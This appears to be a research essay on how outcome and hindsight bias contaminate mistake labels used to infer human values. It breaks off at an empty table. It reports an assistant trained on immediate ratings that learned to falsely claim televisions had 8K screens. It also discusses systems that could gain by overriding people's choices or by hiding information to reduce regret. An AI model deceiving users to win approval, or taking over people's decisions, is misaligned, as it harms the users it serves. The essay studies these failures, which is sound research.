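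### How the settings compare

The studies use different scales, but converting their results to Cohen's d makes some of them roughly comparable. If the opinions behind each yes-or-no verdict are normally distributed, the gap between 24% and 57% in the drawbridge case corresponds to a d of about 0.9. A shift of 30 percentage points among anesthesiologists corresponds to at least 0.77, and to more if most of them approved or disapproved of the care to begin with. In the study by Aiyer and colleagues, lay people's judgments of the heart operation gave values of 1.10 for a physician's decision and 0.77 for a patient's.

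These figures are no reason to think that anesthesiologists are much less influenced by outcomes than lay people are. The lay evaluators were comparing a success with a death, which is a larger contrast than between two injuries. But nobody has given the same case to both groups, so the effect of expertise remains uncertain.

The strength of the effect varies. It was too small to detect in six of the 21 anesthesia cases. Pilots gave nearly the same verdicts when they were told that the flight ended safely as when they were not told how it ended. Punishments in the dice game depended less on luck when the agent had clearly tried hard, and coaches relied less on the result when they had better measures of a player's performance. Brownback and Kuhn also cite an experiment by McCabe and colleagues (2003) in which people responded to intentions alone. Good information about the decision seems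 to reduce the influence of the outcome more reliably than professional experience does, although even people who knew exactly how much effort the agent had made were influenced by it.

### Decisions that nobody reviews

In October 1986, the US Army Corps of Engineers had to decide whether to release water from Keystone Dam in Oklahoma. An early release would certainly have caused minor flooding downstream. The Corps held the water back, but heavy rain followed and forced it to release enough to cause severe flooding. The public criticised the Corps harshly, although Mowen, in *Consumer Evaluations of Decision Makers When Process Conflicts with Outcome*, considers the decision probably correct given what the Corps knew. If the rain had stopped, few people would have asked whether holding the water was reckless.

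Mowen turned the case into an experiment in which both good and bad decisions could turn out well or badly. Participants imagined living below a dam whose manager decided to hold the water. In one version, releasing water early would flood 300 homes for certain, while holding it would flood 600 homes if it rained and none if it did not. Holding the water was therefore the better choice only if the chance of rain was below 50%. Mowen varied that chance and, separately, whether it rained. Participants showed a strong outcome bias even though they knew the odds the manager had faced.

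Outside experiments, evaluators rarely see bad decisions that turn out well. Negligence suits require an injury, and the anesthesia project collected claims from patients who said they had been harmed. An article in HRZone points out that people in aviation are much more likely to report unsafe behaviour when it ends badly than when it ends well.

This selection would distort the record even if every reviewer were perfect. In the earlier example of 1,000 operations, half of them by careless surgeons, a hospital that reviews only failures examines 125. A perfect reviewer finds carelessness in 100 of them and clears the other 25. Anyone relying on the record would then conclude that 80% of operations are careless, when the true figure is 50%. The record also omits 400 of the 500 careless operations because the patients were lucky.

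The distortion is worse if someone treats every decision without a recorded mistake as sound. Each verdict the reviewer gave is still correct, but a careless operation then counts as a mistake if it fails and as sound if it succeeds.

Reviewing more cases would help only if evaluators recognised mistakes that happened to turn out well. The pilots who judged close calls had all the facts about the weather but still rated those flights much like uneventful ones.

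Decision-makers can also influence which outcomes others see, and they have an incentive to publicise the good ones. In one version of Brownback and Kuhn's game, the agent decided whether to show the principal the roll before the principal chose a punishment. Agents revealed 85% of wins but only 46% of losses, and 64% were willing to pay to reveal a win. A company's own account of its decisions may therefore contain too many lucky successes, while the files of its insurers and regulators contain too many failures.

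## How contaminated labels distort inferred values

Any record of mistakes that people compile after the event is likely to contain labels that depend on luck. To illustrate the effect on a value learner, we can turn ratings from an experiment into labels and work out what the learner would infer. Only the ratings are real data, and the calculations don't estimate how any existing system behaves.

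### From ratings to labels

When Aiyer and colleagues asked people to rate the physician's decision to operate, the average rating was 1.81 after a success (standard deviation 0.84) and 0.45 after a failure (standard deviation 1.55). A rating below zero means the evaluator thinks the decision was wrong, so it can stand in for a mistake label. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 2% fall below zero after a success and about 39% after a failure.

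These percentages are rough. People could only give whole numbers from −3 to 3, and counting only ratings that would round to −1 or lower reduces the figure after a failure to 27%. People also judged the patient less harshly than the physician, and the same calculation for the patient's own decision gives 25% after a failure. The 39% is therefore towards the upper end of what this experiment supports.

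How often evaluators call a choice a mistake depends on how often it fails. They do so 1.6% of the time when the choice succeeds and 38.6% of the time when it fails, so at an 8% risk of failure the overall rate is 0.92 × 1.6% + 0.08 × 38.6%, or about 4.6%.

| Decisions that evaluators review | Share they call a mistake |
|---|---|
| All of them, when 8% fail | 4.5% |
| All of them, when 50% fail | 20% |
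| Only the ones that failed | 39% |

The decision is equally good in every row, so uncontaminated labels would give the same share each time. The bypass operation would be a poor choice at a 50% risk of death, because the man would live an average of 7.5 more years with it and ten without it. The second row must therefore describe a different choice that is just as sensible given its odds, such as a cheap, harmless treatment that helps half the people who try it. The calculation assumes that success and failure would shift ratings of that choice as much as they shifted ratings of the operation.

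### What the learner would conclude

Suppose a value learner is given the choices and the labels but not the outcomes. Evaluators fault the operation 4.5% of the time and the cheap treatment 20% of the time. The learner also has the failure rates, which are higher for the treatment, so it may infer that people dislike frequent failure itself, apart from the harm it does. When choosing for someone, it might then pick a worse treatment that rarely fails over one that works half the time. If its labels come only from reviews of failed operations, it may infer that a large share of the patients who accept surgery don't really want it.

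A learner that is given the outcomes has a different problem. Its data include two men who had the same information and aims and chose the same operation, yet evaluators are about 25 times as likely to fault the one who died. If the learner treats these judgments as correct, it will infer that a good planner knows in advance when the operation will fail and declines it. By this standard, everyone who takes risks sometimes plans badly, even people who always choose the better odds.

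Labels that make people look less rational than they are could distort a learner's picture of their values, and would also make taking over their decisions look more beneficial than it is. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI system that tries to maximise a person's reward and can replace the person's way of choosing with another. If the person is less than fully rational, the system gains by replacing it. The obvious objection is that this violates the person's self-determination, which they point out their model cannot represent.

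### Where a label enters the calculation

A learner should weigh labels against its other evidence about the person. Some existing models explain odd choices by weighing several possible causes, and a label would fit into these models as one more piece of evidence.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a person by what they want, what they believe, how much random error affects their choices, and how they treat the future. Some of their simulated people discount hyperbolically, which means that a reward becomes disproportionately attractive when it is close. Such a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. If θ stands for the whole description and a for the person's actions, the model applies Bayes' rule:

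P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) × P(θ).

In an example from Evans and colleagues, a person walks through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Over three trips, the person eats twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café, reaching the café by a long detour that avoids the doughnut shop. Under a model that allows only for random error, these choices imply a preference for doughnuts. Their model assigns a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café but sometimes giving in to temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought the person preferred the café.

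Evans and colleagues did not use mistake labels, but adding a label L would only require another factor:

P(θ | a, L) ∝ P(L | a, θ) × P(a | θ) × P(θ).

The new factor is the probability that an evaluator would give this label to this action if the description θ were true. Suppose an evaluator calls one of the visits to the doughnut shop a mistake. If the evaluator noticed the person giving in to temptation, the label is evidence that the person prefers the café. But an evaluator might also call the visit a mistake because the doughnuts gave the person food poisoning, even if the person loves doughnuts. A learner that overlooks this possibility will use the wrong value for the new factor.

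A designer choosing a value might look at how well people spot mistakes in experiments. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, showed people animations of an agent that could pursue the wrong goal out of confusion, plan too few steps ahead, or slip while carrying out a plan. In one maze, the agent wants a red gem behind two locked doors. It uses its only key on the first door before collecting the others, and gets stuck at the second. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though it could no longer reach that gem. Under a model that allowed only for random slips, the inferred goal shifted towards a yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach. The full model, which included planning errors, closely matched people's judgments across all the mazes (a correlation of 0.87).

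Alanqary and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had made a mistake. Everyone answered correctly when it had not. When it had, 81% noticed the mistake in the maze task and 70% in a second task, where the agent stacked lettered blocks to spell a word. Participants identified slips of action correctly only 20% of the time. The samples were small (18 and 27 people). Participants could often tell what the agent wanted but not say what had gone wrong, so a label may record less than the evaluator understood.

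These puzzles contained no gambles. An agent locked itself out only by planning badly, so the outcome was fair evidence of a mistake. In operations, investments and other decisions where a sound choice can fail, a designer who relied on such findings would be wrong to expect evaluators to catch most mistakes and rarely fault a sound choice.

More recent models include more kinds of error. *More Than Irrational* (2025), for example, infers the limits of a person's memory from choices that otherwise look irrational. For simplicity, it assumes that the person and the learner both know how the world works. This assumption leaves out hindsight bias, which can make the learner wrong about what the person could have known.

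### Two accounts of one patient

Suppose a value learner starts with two equally probable accounts of the man who accepted the bypass operation and died. In one, he planned soundly and valued work and travel enough to accept an 8% risk of death. In the other, he cared above all about being alive next month and accepted the operation recklessly. Both accounts predict what he did. Evaluators who have more information about him than the learner has can say whether his choice served his aims, and one of them labels it a mistake.

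The learner expects evaluators to give this label to a reckless choice with probability 0.8 and to a sound one with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule,

P(reckless | label) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89.

But the operation failed, and after a failure about 39% of evaluators fault even a sound decision. With the correct figure,

P(reckless | label) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.39) = 0.67.

The label is still evidence of recklessness, but it multiplies the odds by about two instead of eight. With either of the lower rates mentioned earlier, 25% or 27%, the probability of recklessness would be about 75%, well below 89%.

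The error grows quickly as more evaluators agree. If five evaluators judge the case independently and all call the choice a mistake, the learner multiplies the odds by eight five times and reaches 32,768 to 1. The correct odds are (0.8/0.39)⁵, or about 36 to 1. The learner's odds are about four times too high after one label and about 900 times too high after five. It would then need very strong evidence from other sources to infer that the man simply wanted to travel.

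Even 36 to 1 is too high if the evaluators share other errors, perhaps because they come from the same profession or have all read the same misleading summary. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured this problem among ten language models that judged which of two answers was better. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of about 0.2, so their ten verdicts provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges would, even when all ten agreed. If the five evaluators' errors were as correlated as the models', their verdicts would be worth about 2.7 independent ones, and the odds would fall to roughly 7 to 1. If the evaluators were all repeating a single opinion, the odds would be 2 to 1. Nobody has measured the correlation for people judging this operation, so the true figure could lie anywhere in that range.

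A learner therefore needs to account for why evaluators agree. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, continues to allow for two explanations as verdicts come in: that the label is correct and that the evaluators share a bias.

### Sound choices discarded and reckless ones kept

If the man planned soundly, his choice was good evidence of what he valued. A learner that attributes the choice to recklessness ignores this evidence, or concludes that he would have wanted someone to stop him. It might then steer similar patients away from an operation they want.

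The opposite error occurs when a reckless choice turns out well. Suppose the man did care most about surviving the month, and that evaluators who know this rate his decision 1.7 points lower than a sound one, whatever the result. This figure is an assumption, chosen because it makes about 80% of evaluators fault him after a failure, as the learner expects. It also determines how they judge him if he lives.

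| The man | Share who call his choice a mistake if he lives | Share who do so if he dies |
|---|---|---|
| Plans soundly and values activity | 2% | 39% |
| Plans recklessly and values survival | 45% | 79% |

If he lives, more than half of the evaluators judge that he made no mistake. Suppose one of them records "not a mistake". The learner assigns this verdict a probability of 90% if the choice was sound and 20% if it was reckless, so it calculates an 82% probability that he planned soundly. The correct rates after a success are 98% and 55%, which would give only 64%. As a result, the learner overestimates the probability that he didn't mind risking his life.

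Gorman and Armstrong warn about this kind of error. A learner that takes the lucky man's choice at face value may recommend more gambles of the same kind, some of which he would lose.

When failure is rare, evaluators miss far more mistakes than they wrongly allege. Suppose 1,000 men who planned soundly and 1,000 who chose recklessly all have the operation, and 8% of each group die. Evaluators wrongly fault about 45 of the sound planners and wrongly clear about 525 of the reckless men, mostly because 920 of the reckless men survived. If evaluators review only the deaths, they fault 39% of the sound planners and clear 21% of the reckless men, so false accusations become the more common error. But if the learner then treats every unreviewed choice as sound, it counts about 937 of the 1,000 reckless choices as expressions of what the men wanted.

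### When a majority vote helps

A designer might collect several labels for each choice and keep the majority verdict. This would help the sound planner who dies, because only 39% of evaluators fault him. If their verdicts are independent, the chance that a majority calls his choice a mistake is 29% for a panel of five, 12% for a panel of 25, and about 1% for a panel of 101.

Voting stops helping when the decision is a closer call. Suppose evaluators rate a decision x points lower than the operation, whatever the outcome. Its average rating is then 1.81 − x after a success and 0.45 − x after a failure. If x is between 0.45 and 1.81, the average is positive after a success and negative after a failure. If the ratings follow a bell curve, most evaluators then approve of the decision when it succeeds and fault it when it fails.

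In the middle of this range, the averages are 0.68 and −0.68. A single evaluator faults the decision 21% of the time after a success and 67% after a failure, while a majority of five faults it 7% and 79% of the time. Adding evaluators moves these figures towards 0% and 100%, until the label depends only on how the decision turned out. The reckless patient also falls within this range, so a large panel would fault him only if he died.

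*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this result. Circumstances that affect all the voters can change each voter's chance of being right. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that circumstances push this chance below one half. Here the shared circumstance is the outcome. After a failed bypass operation, each evaluator still has a 61% chance of judging a sound planner correctly, so the majority of a large enough group will be right. For a sound decision in the range where the verdict flips, that majority will be wrong whenever the decision fails. If a sound decision in the middle of that range fails half the time, a single evaluator is wrong about 44% of the time, and the majority's error rate rises towards 50% as many more evaluators are added.

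Averaging the ratings instead of counting votes has a similar limit. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) explains that averaging doesn't reduce any bias that all the evaluators share. Individual biases average out only to the extent that they differ. If twelve evaluators have had such similar training that their individual biases have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their ratings reduces bias about as much as averaging the ratings of 1.1 independent evaluators would. Random error still falls to 0.29 of a single evaluator's, so the panel's verdicts become much more consistent but not much less biased.

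The bell curve may also hide a division between two kinds of evaluator. Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Outcome or Strategy?*, asked 30 people online to rate the intelligence of a cartoon mouse searching a maze for food. Some mice searched efficiently and found the food quickly, while others searched just as efficiently but happened to look in the wrong room first. A group of 19 participants rated the lucky and unlucky mice about the same (4.3 and 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5). A smaller group gave the lucky mice 4.9 and the unlucky ones 3.3. This smaller group also gave 4.9 to mice that searched less sensibly but reached the food sooner because the researchers had secretly given them information about its location.

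When the animation stopped before the mouse found anything, the smaller group gave good and bad searches nearly the same rating. These people seem to have waited for the result before forming an opinion.

A vote removes the influence of the other evaluators only if most resemble the larger group, which can't be taken for granted. Most participants in the study by Aiyer and colleagues thought outcomes should count, and the share of evaluators who judge by outcomes may also change with working conditions. In a later paper, *Plans or Outcomes* (2021), Kryven, Ullman and colleagues report that people judge intelligence by plans when they have enough context and mental capacity, and fall back on outcomes when either is limited. Someone paid to label hundreds of short case descriptions may have little context and little mental capacity to spare.

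### Different traces of outcome bias and hindsight bias

Outcome bias changes the evaluator's verdict but not the stated odds. The learner sees that the man knew of an 8% risk and accepted it, and that an evaluator called this a mistake. His beliefs don't explain the label, so the learner supposes either that he acted on them wrongly or that he wanted something else.

Hindsight bias also changes the learner's picture of what the man could have known, which can damage its model of his planning or of his values. Suppose the evaluator, looking back, records that the risk was plainly about 15%. If the man had told his family that it was 8%, he now looks overconfident even though his estimate was accurate, and the learner may correct for this supposed overconfidence whenever he gives an opinion about a risk. If there is no record of what he believed, the learner may assume that he knowingly accepted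 a 15% risk and infer that he cared less about survival than he did.

*Information Projection* (Madarász, 2012) analyses this kind of error mathematically, assuming that people overestimate how likely others are to have the information they have themselves. In one example, Tanya goes to dinner at Alex's house, where he will serve either fish or meat. If he is kind, he tries to serve whichever she prefers, and if he is selfish, he serves his own favourite. Tanya thinks he is equally likely to be kind or selfish. Alex has only a hint about her taste that is right two times in three, but Tanya assumes he knows which dish she prefers.

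| What Tanya is served | Chance that Alex is kind, reasoning correctly | Chance that Alex is kind, if she assumes he knows her taste |
|---|---|---|
| The dish she prefers | 57% | 67% |
| The other dish | 40% | 0% |
| Average over both cases | 50% | 39% |

Tanya gives Alex a little too much credit when the dinner suits her and far too much blame when it doesn't. On average, she thinks worse of him than she should, mistaking his ignorance for a lack of concern for her. A value learner could make the same mistake if its labels come from evaluators who overestimate what the chooser knew.

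Madarász applies the model to a radiologist who misses a small tumour on an X-ray. The tumour is much easier to find on the original image once an evaluator knows where it is, so missing it looks incompetent. Madarász proves that such an evaluator underestimates experts on average, whatever the evaluator believed about them at the start. Reviewing more cases therefore won't correct the error by itself.

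Experts who expect such reviews may also change what they do. In the model, physicians order too many tests that reveal what evaluators will later know anyway, because this narrows the gap between their knowledge and the evaluators'. They avoid tests whose ambiguous results, such as a blurry mammogram, will later look like clear warnings. A learner that watches these physicians might infer that they value needless scans. In that case the bias has distorted the behaviour as well as the labels, so deleting the labels would not remove it.

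*Normative assumptions* distinguishes regretting an action from regretting its outcome. Someone who says "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it!" gives evidence of having planned badly, while someone who only wishes an operation had worked does not. If a form has only a box marked "mistake", both people may tick it.

### Why structured error is worse than noise

Random errors in labels are much less harmful than errors that follow the outcome. If evaluators made mistakes 20% of the time regardless of the outcome, a majority of 25 independent evaluators would be wrong less than once in 2,000 cases. A learner could also estimate the error rate from how often evaluators disagree, and give each label less weight. Errors that follow the outcome are harder to detect because the learner may treat their pattern as part of what it is meant to learn.

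Armstrong makes this point about behaviour with an example based on anchoring. Suppose people value a cordless keyboard at $25 on average, with random variation of about $5. If they first have to think about the last two digits of their social security number, s, the price they will pay moves a quarter of the way towards that number:

price = ¾ × $25 + ¼ × s + random variation.

A learner might start with the simplest explanation, that the keyboard is worth $25 to them and their choices are noisy. This could fit a few observations. But the digits average about 50, so as observations accumulate, the average price approaches $31.25 and noise around $25 explains the data less well.

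People may value the keyboard at $25 and suffer from anchoring, or they may truly value it more when their social security number ends in a higher number. Both explanations use the same formula and differ only in whether it belongs to the planner or the reward. They predict the same prices and are about equally complicated, so we can't choose between them by collecting more data or by preferring the simpler one.

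Mistake labels are supposed to resolve ambiguity about what a person values, but contaminated labels are ambiguous in the same way. Evaluators call the operation a mistake 2% of the time after a success and 39% of the time after a failure. They may be biased, or a choice may really be worse when it fails. Both explanations fit the labels equally well, and collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't help the learner distinguish them. The learner also needs an assumption about which facts are allowed to affect whether a choice was a mistake.

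Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied how wrong assumptions about the way people choose affect learners that infer rewards from behaviour. In their analysis, a person with the true reward R* behaves according to a rule g, so an observer sees the policy g(R*). The learner assumes a different rule, f, and settles on a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*). They then examine how far R′ can be from R*, using a measure that is zero when the two rewards rank every possible policy in the same order. They conclude that a very mild error in the assumed rule can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

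Skalse and Abate's theorems do not cover mistake labels. But if a learner uses labels to learn how people turn their aims into actions, contaminated labels teach it a wrong rule, and the theorems suggest that even slight contamination could matter. The effect may sometimes be small, since some wrong rules still lead to nearly the right reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who tested learners with various models of human error taken from psychology. Wrong models produced large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

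## Outcome knowledge in AI training: human raters and model judges

Knowing the outcome can bias raters, but someone who rates an AI system's advice may also rate it more accurately after seeing what the advice led to. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a training method on this principle in *RLHS*, and their results seem to conflict with the view that outcomes should not affect evaluators' verdicts.

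### Rating advice after its result

Developers often train AI assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate the assistant's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Raters usually judge an answer right after reading it. When the answer recommends a purchase, they have to predict how the purchase will turn out. The assistant can influence that prediction, so it may earn a high rating by making a product sound better than it is.

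Liang and colleagues describe the problem with two values. Let s be the state of the world, such as whether a television really has the screen a shopper needs. Let z be the shopper's state of mind after talking to the assistant, and U(s, z) the benefit the shopper can expect in that state of the world, given what they will now do. Then

foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

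hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w).

Here b stands for the shopper's beliefs about the world, which depend on the conversation. P stands for the predictions of a world model, an AI model that predicts consequences. It uses the information w, which leaves out the conversation. Good advice raises the hindsight value by leading the shopper to a better choice, while advice that only makes the shopper more optimistic raises only the foresight value.

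Suppose the shopper needs an 8K screen and the assistant falsely says that a television has one. A suitable television is worth 1 to the shopper and an unsuitable one is worth −1. If the shopper is 95% confident that the assistant is right, the foresight value of buying is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the world model has the correct specifications, the hindsight value is −1.

Making people live with bad advice to collect their ratings would be slow and sometimes unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences. The assistant answers a simulated user's questions. The user then picks one of three options or none, and a world model supplies the result, such as whether the product meets the user's requirement. The rater, who may be a person or another AI model, compares the assistant's service with an alternative only after this result is available. Training then proceeds as usual. The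 world model may make errors, but the assistant cannot exploit them by misleading the user, because the world model doesn't receive the conversation as input.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about courses. The assistant could see a table of the three options and their features, while the user had to ask about them. The assistants were small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, the rater and the world model. The advice scored 0 if the user chose nothing, −1 if the user chose an unsuitable option, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, buying a suitable television for $500 when the cheapest suitable one cost $400 would score 0.8.

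When the shopping assistant was trained on immediate ratings, its ratings rose while the users' true scores fell below zero. It learned, for example, to falsely claim that televisions had 8K screens. When it was trained on hindsight ratings, satisfaction and true scores both rose.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two assistants, which differed only in their training. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Those who had bought something could then keep or return it.

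| Assistant's training | Rating before the result (1 to 5) | Rating after the result | True score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Participants rated the assistants almost identically before the result, so their ratings did not reveal that one assistant was leading people to much worse purchases. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction before the result did not correlate significantly with the true score. The human study covered only shopping, and participants chose from set questions and received prewritten answers. But the improvement in honesty may extend beyond shopping. On a separate set of tests for made-up information, the original Llama-3-8B model scored 0.44, the version trained on immediate shopping ratings scored 0.43, and the version trained on hindsight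 ratings scored 0.50.

### Whether the result served someone, and whether the choice was an error

The shoppers were judging whether they had been served well, and knowing the result helped them. Someone who labels a choice a mistake has to judge whether it was an error given what the chooser knew, and knowing the outcome can distort that judgment.

The results in the shopping study were also unusually good evidence about the advice, because the television's screen did not depend on luck after the purchase and the assistant normally had the correct information in its table. A shopper who learned that the screen was not 8K had found a false claim that the assistant could have avoided. The discovery was not evidence of a similar mistake by the shopper, who had reasonably relied on the assistant.

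Most shoppers who used the dishonest assistant probably chose sensibly from false information. A value learner that treated every return as evidence of a shopper's mistake might instead infer that these shoppers were bad at acting on their preferences. If it had no record of the returns, it might infer that they didn't care about 8K screens. The better conclusion is that they wanted such a screen and the assistant misled them.

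Luck causes less trouble for training an assistant than for labelling a single choice, because training can average over many cases. Suppose an assistant advises 100 men like the 55-year-old heart patient and is scored on how many years each man goes on to live. If all of them have the operation, about eight die from it, but the average is 13.8 years, compared with ten if all of them decline. The eight families may give terrible feedback, but the average still correctly favours the operation. An evaluator who labelled the eight men's choices as mistakes would be wrong each time, and collecting more cases would not correct those labels.

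This averaging works only if the feedback reflects how good or bad each result was. If the operation's risk of death were 40%, it would offer an average of nine years, which is worse than declining. But if raters compared one man who had the operation with one who declined, and always preferred the advice given to the man who lived longer, they would prefer the advice to operate in 60% of comparisons. An assistant trained to give the preferred advice would therefore recommend the operation. Liang and colleagues also collected comparisons, so a similar problem could arise if their method were used for advice about gambles. Showing raters a range of simulated results instead of one would help, because they could weigh the deaths against the extra years.

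Raters may also penalize an assistant for bad luck more than the harm to the user warrants. If they penalize a death so heavily that no number of good results can offset it, the assistant will learn to discourage even sensible operations. Hindsight feedback removes the incentive to create false hopes, but raters can still show outcome bias whenever a good recommendation can fail.

### Regret as evidence of what people want

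The shoppers' returns are a simple measure of regret. *Normative assumptions* proposes regret as one way to choose between accounts of a person that predict the same behaviour. A designer would assume that people's feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about their rewards.

Its example is a person who has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. The person says "I'm happy with my gift" after receiving the sword, and would have said "I'm unhappy with my gift" after receiving the phone. It seems obvious that they prefer the sword, but a learner that treats speech as just another action cannot infer this. Armstrong gives the reward four weights:

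- α is how much more the person values the sword than the phone.
- β is how much they value saying "happy" over "unhappy", whatever the gift.
- γ is the extra value of saying "happy" after getting the sword.
- δ is the extra value of saying "happy" after getting the phone.

A fully rational person will speak this way if β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0. Neither condition contains α, so the person could want the phone and simply value saying these words. Assuming that regret is truthful adds the condition α ≥ 0, which means that they value the sword at least as much as the phone.

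This still doesn't settle whether the person is rational. They might want the sword, also want to lie about it, and fail completely at lying. Watching them try to influence the draw would help. If they try to get the sword and are then happy to have it, the simplest explanation is that they plan well and speak honestly. Explaining them as acting rationally but speaking irrationally requires a more complicated planner. A preference for simpler explanations cannot separate planner from reward by itself, but it becomes useful once the designer has assumed that regret is truthful.

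However, people do not always express regret truthfully. Someone may claim to like the phone because a beloved but formal relative has just given it to them. If the assumption needs a long list of such exceptions, its simplicity is a much weaker reason to accept it. Armstrong suggests asking people when expressions of regret are likely to be genuine, though this also requires assuming that their answers are correct. A reader of the post raised the case of someone who regrets every choice, whose preferences could not be inferred from their regret.

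The gift in Armstrong's example depends on chance, so unhappiness with the phone is evidence about the person's reward but not about their planning. Suppose they had turned down $20 to enter the draw. "I wish I had got the sword" would still be evidence that they wanted it. "I should have taken the $20" sounds like a judgment of the decision, but the result of the draw doesn't change the odds they faced when they decided. If they would have been pleased with the same decision after winning the sword, the remark probably reflects outcome bias. Regret about an action is evidence of bad planning only if it rests on what the person knew when they acted.

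Armstrong also warns that relying on regret alone could produce a system that merely minimises regret. Such a system might hide information. In Baron and Hershey's gambles, evaluators rated the choice of a certain $200 lower when the rejected gamble would have won. If choosers feel the same way, an assistant could reduce their regret without improving their choices by never telling them how the rejected option turned out.

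### Hindsight in the judgments of language models

Liang and colleagues used a language model to rate most of the advice, and developers now commonly use such models as judges. A model that could ignore outcomes would be a cheap source of labels unaffected by them. In Toubia and colleagues' study, simulated participants approved of the heart operation whether or not the patient survived. They may have ignored the outcome, or they may simply have favoured medical treatment.

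Tests of early models gave little reason for confidence in model judges. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight experiments on human judgment with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b. GPT-4's answers were closest to people's. The models tended to exaggerate effects found in people, partly because their answers varied less. According to *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), the models showed much larger effects than people did in a test of hindsight and legal responsibility.

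These models' answers varied so little that asking one of them many times would have produced agreement without removing its bias. All four models are now far out of date, so their results are a reason to test current models but not a good guide to how the current ones behave.

Medical cases are useful for studying hindsight bias because a patient's record often continues long after the decision an evaluator has to judge. Matsuura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning*, studied how access to future data affects models' clinical judgments. Nakayashiki reports that the judgments shifted when the models saw complete clinical timelines. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, describes the shifts as consistent with hindsight. Some shift could be reasonable, since a later event may show what was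 already wrong with the patient. The error is to treat a physician who had only the earlier part of the record as having known this too.

A complete record can also make the right questions seem easy to ask. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) gave models medical cases in two ways. In one, the model requested facts one at a time and diagnosed the patient from what it found. In the other, the model first saw the complete case, without the diagnosis, and picked the most useful facts. A fresh session then diagnosed the patient from those facts alone. In a set of 181 cases judged by GPT-5.5, three requests led to the correct diagnosis 33.1% of the time, compared with 73.5% for three facts chosen in hindsight.

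Some requests produced no new information, but this explained only part of the gap. When Ling gave the hindsight version no more facts than the model had obtained by asking, it still reached 63.0%. In 64.6% of cases, six requests did not uncover the fact the model later ranked as most useful.

The result shows how much a judge gains from reading the whole file, although it was not a test of hindsight bias, because nobody asked the models to judge another person's decision. A model that faults a physician for failing to ask an "obvious" question might not have asked it either. Likewise, the tumour that Madarász's radiologist missed is easy to find once the evaluator knows where to look.

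Jhang tested hindsight bias in current models more directly, using 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible results. In one version, the model estimated how likely a result was without knowing the outcome. In another, the model read that the result had occurred, along with an instruction to set this aside and predict from the situation alone. Hindsight bias would make the second estimate higher.

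Jhang formally tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash for a rise in the probability they gave to a reported ending. The probability was slightly lower in all four configurations. Fischhoff's students, by contrast, rated a reported ending an average of 9.2 points higher when they tried to answer as if they did not know it. The materials were too different for an exact comparison, but these models did not show the usual human pattern.

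The instruction to set the result aside seems to matter for some models. Without it, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.9 points higher, and those of Gemini 3.8 Flash at its higher setting were 0.9 points higher. Even without the instruction, the bias was small or absent, because the estimates made with it were below the foresight estimates. Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates without the instruction were probably no more than about two points above its foresight estimates.

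The answer format also affected the measured shift. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one number, the shift at the higher Gemini setting rose by more than four points. Someone who tested a judge in one format and then collected labels in another could therefore misjudge its bias.

Jhang does not identify why the estimates fell. The situations come from a public collection, so the models may have been trained on them. The models may also have overcorrected when told to ignore the result, and random variation in the original estimates could have contributed. The models estimated probabilities, so the experiment did not test whether they would call a person's choice a mistake because it turned out badly.

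### Lessons written after bad luck

*Lessons from Luck* comes closer to testing this, because its models drew lessons from decisions whose outcomes depended on chance. Many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) write notes about what went well or badly and read them before later tasks. Such a note can work much like a mistake label, because an agent that blames a sound decision for an unlucky result may avoid that decision in future.

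Nakayashiki built 256 imaginary tasks, such as sending invoices or exporting sales records, each with two tools that differed only in reliability. A log of past runs showed which tool was better. In a sample task, one tool had succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs (84%) and the other in 145 of 240 (60%). After one more failure, the better tool's record would be 202 of 241, still about 84%.

A scripted agent used one of the tools, and Nakayashiki assigned the result. A model read what happened and wrote a lesson, following instructions from ReasoningBank, a published system for giving agents memories. A fresh session of the same model then saw the log, the result of the previous run and one saved note, and chose a tool for the next run. Nakayashiki tested several kinds of note, including the lesson, a lesson written as if the previous run had ended the other way, and an irrelevant fact. Eleven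 models gave about 90,000 answers in all.

The table shows how often they chose the worse tool.

| Previous run | With the lesson from that run | With a lesson from the opposite result | With an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|
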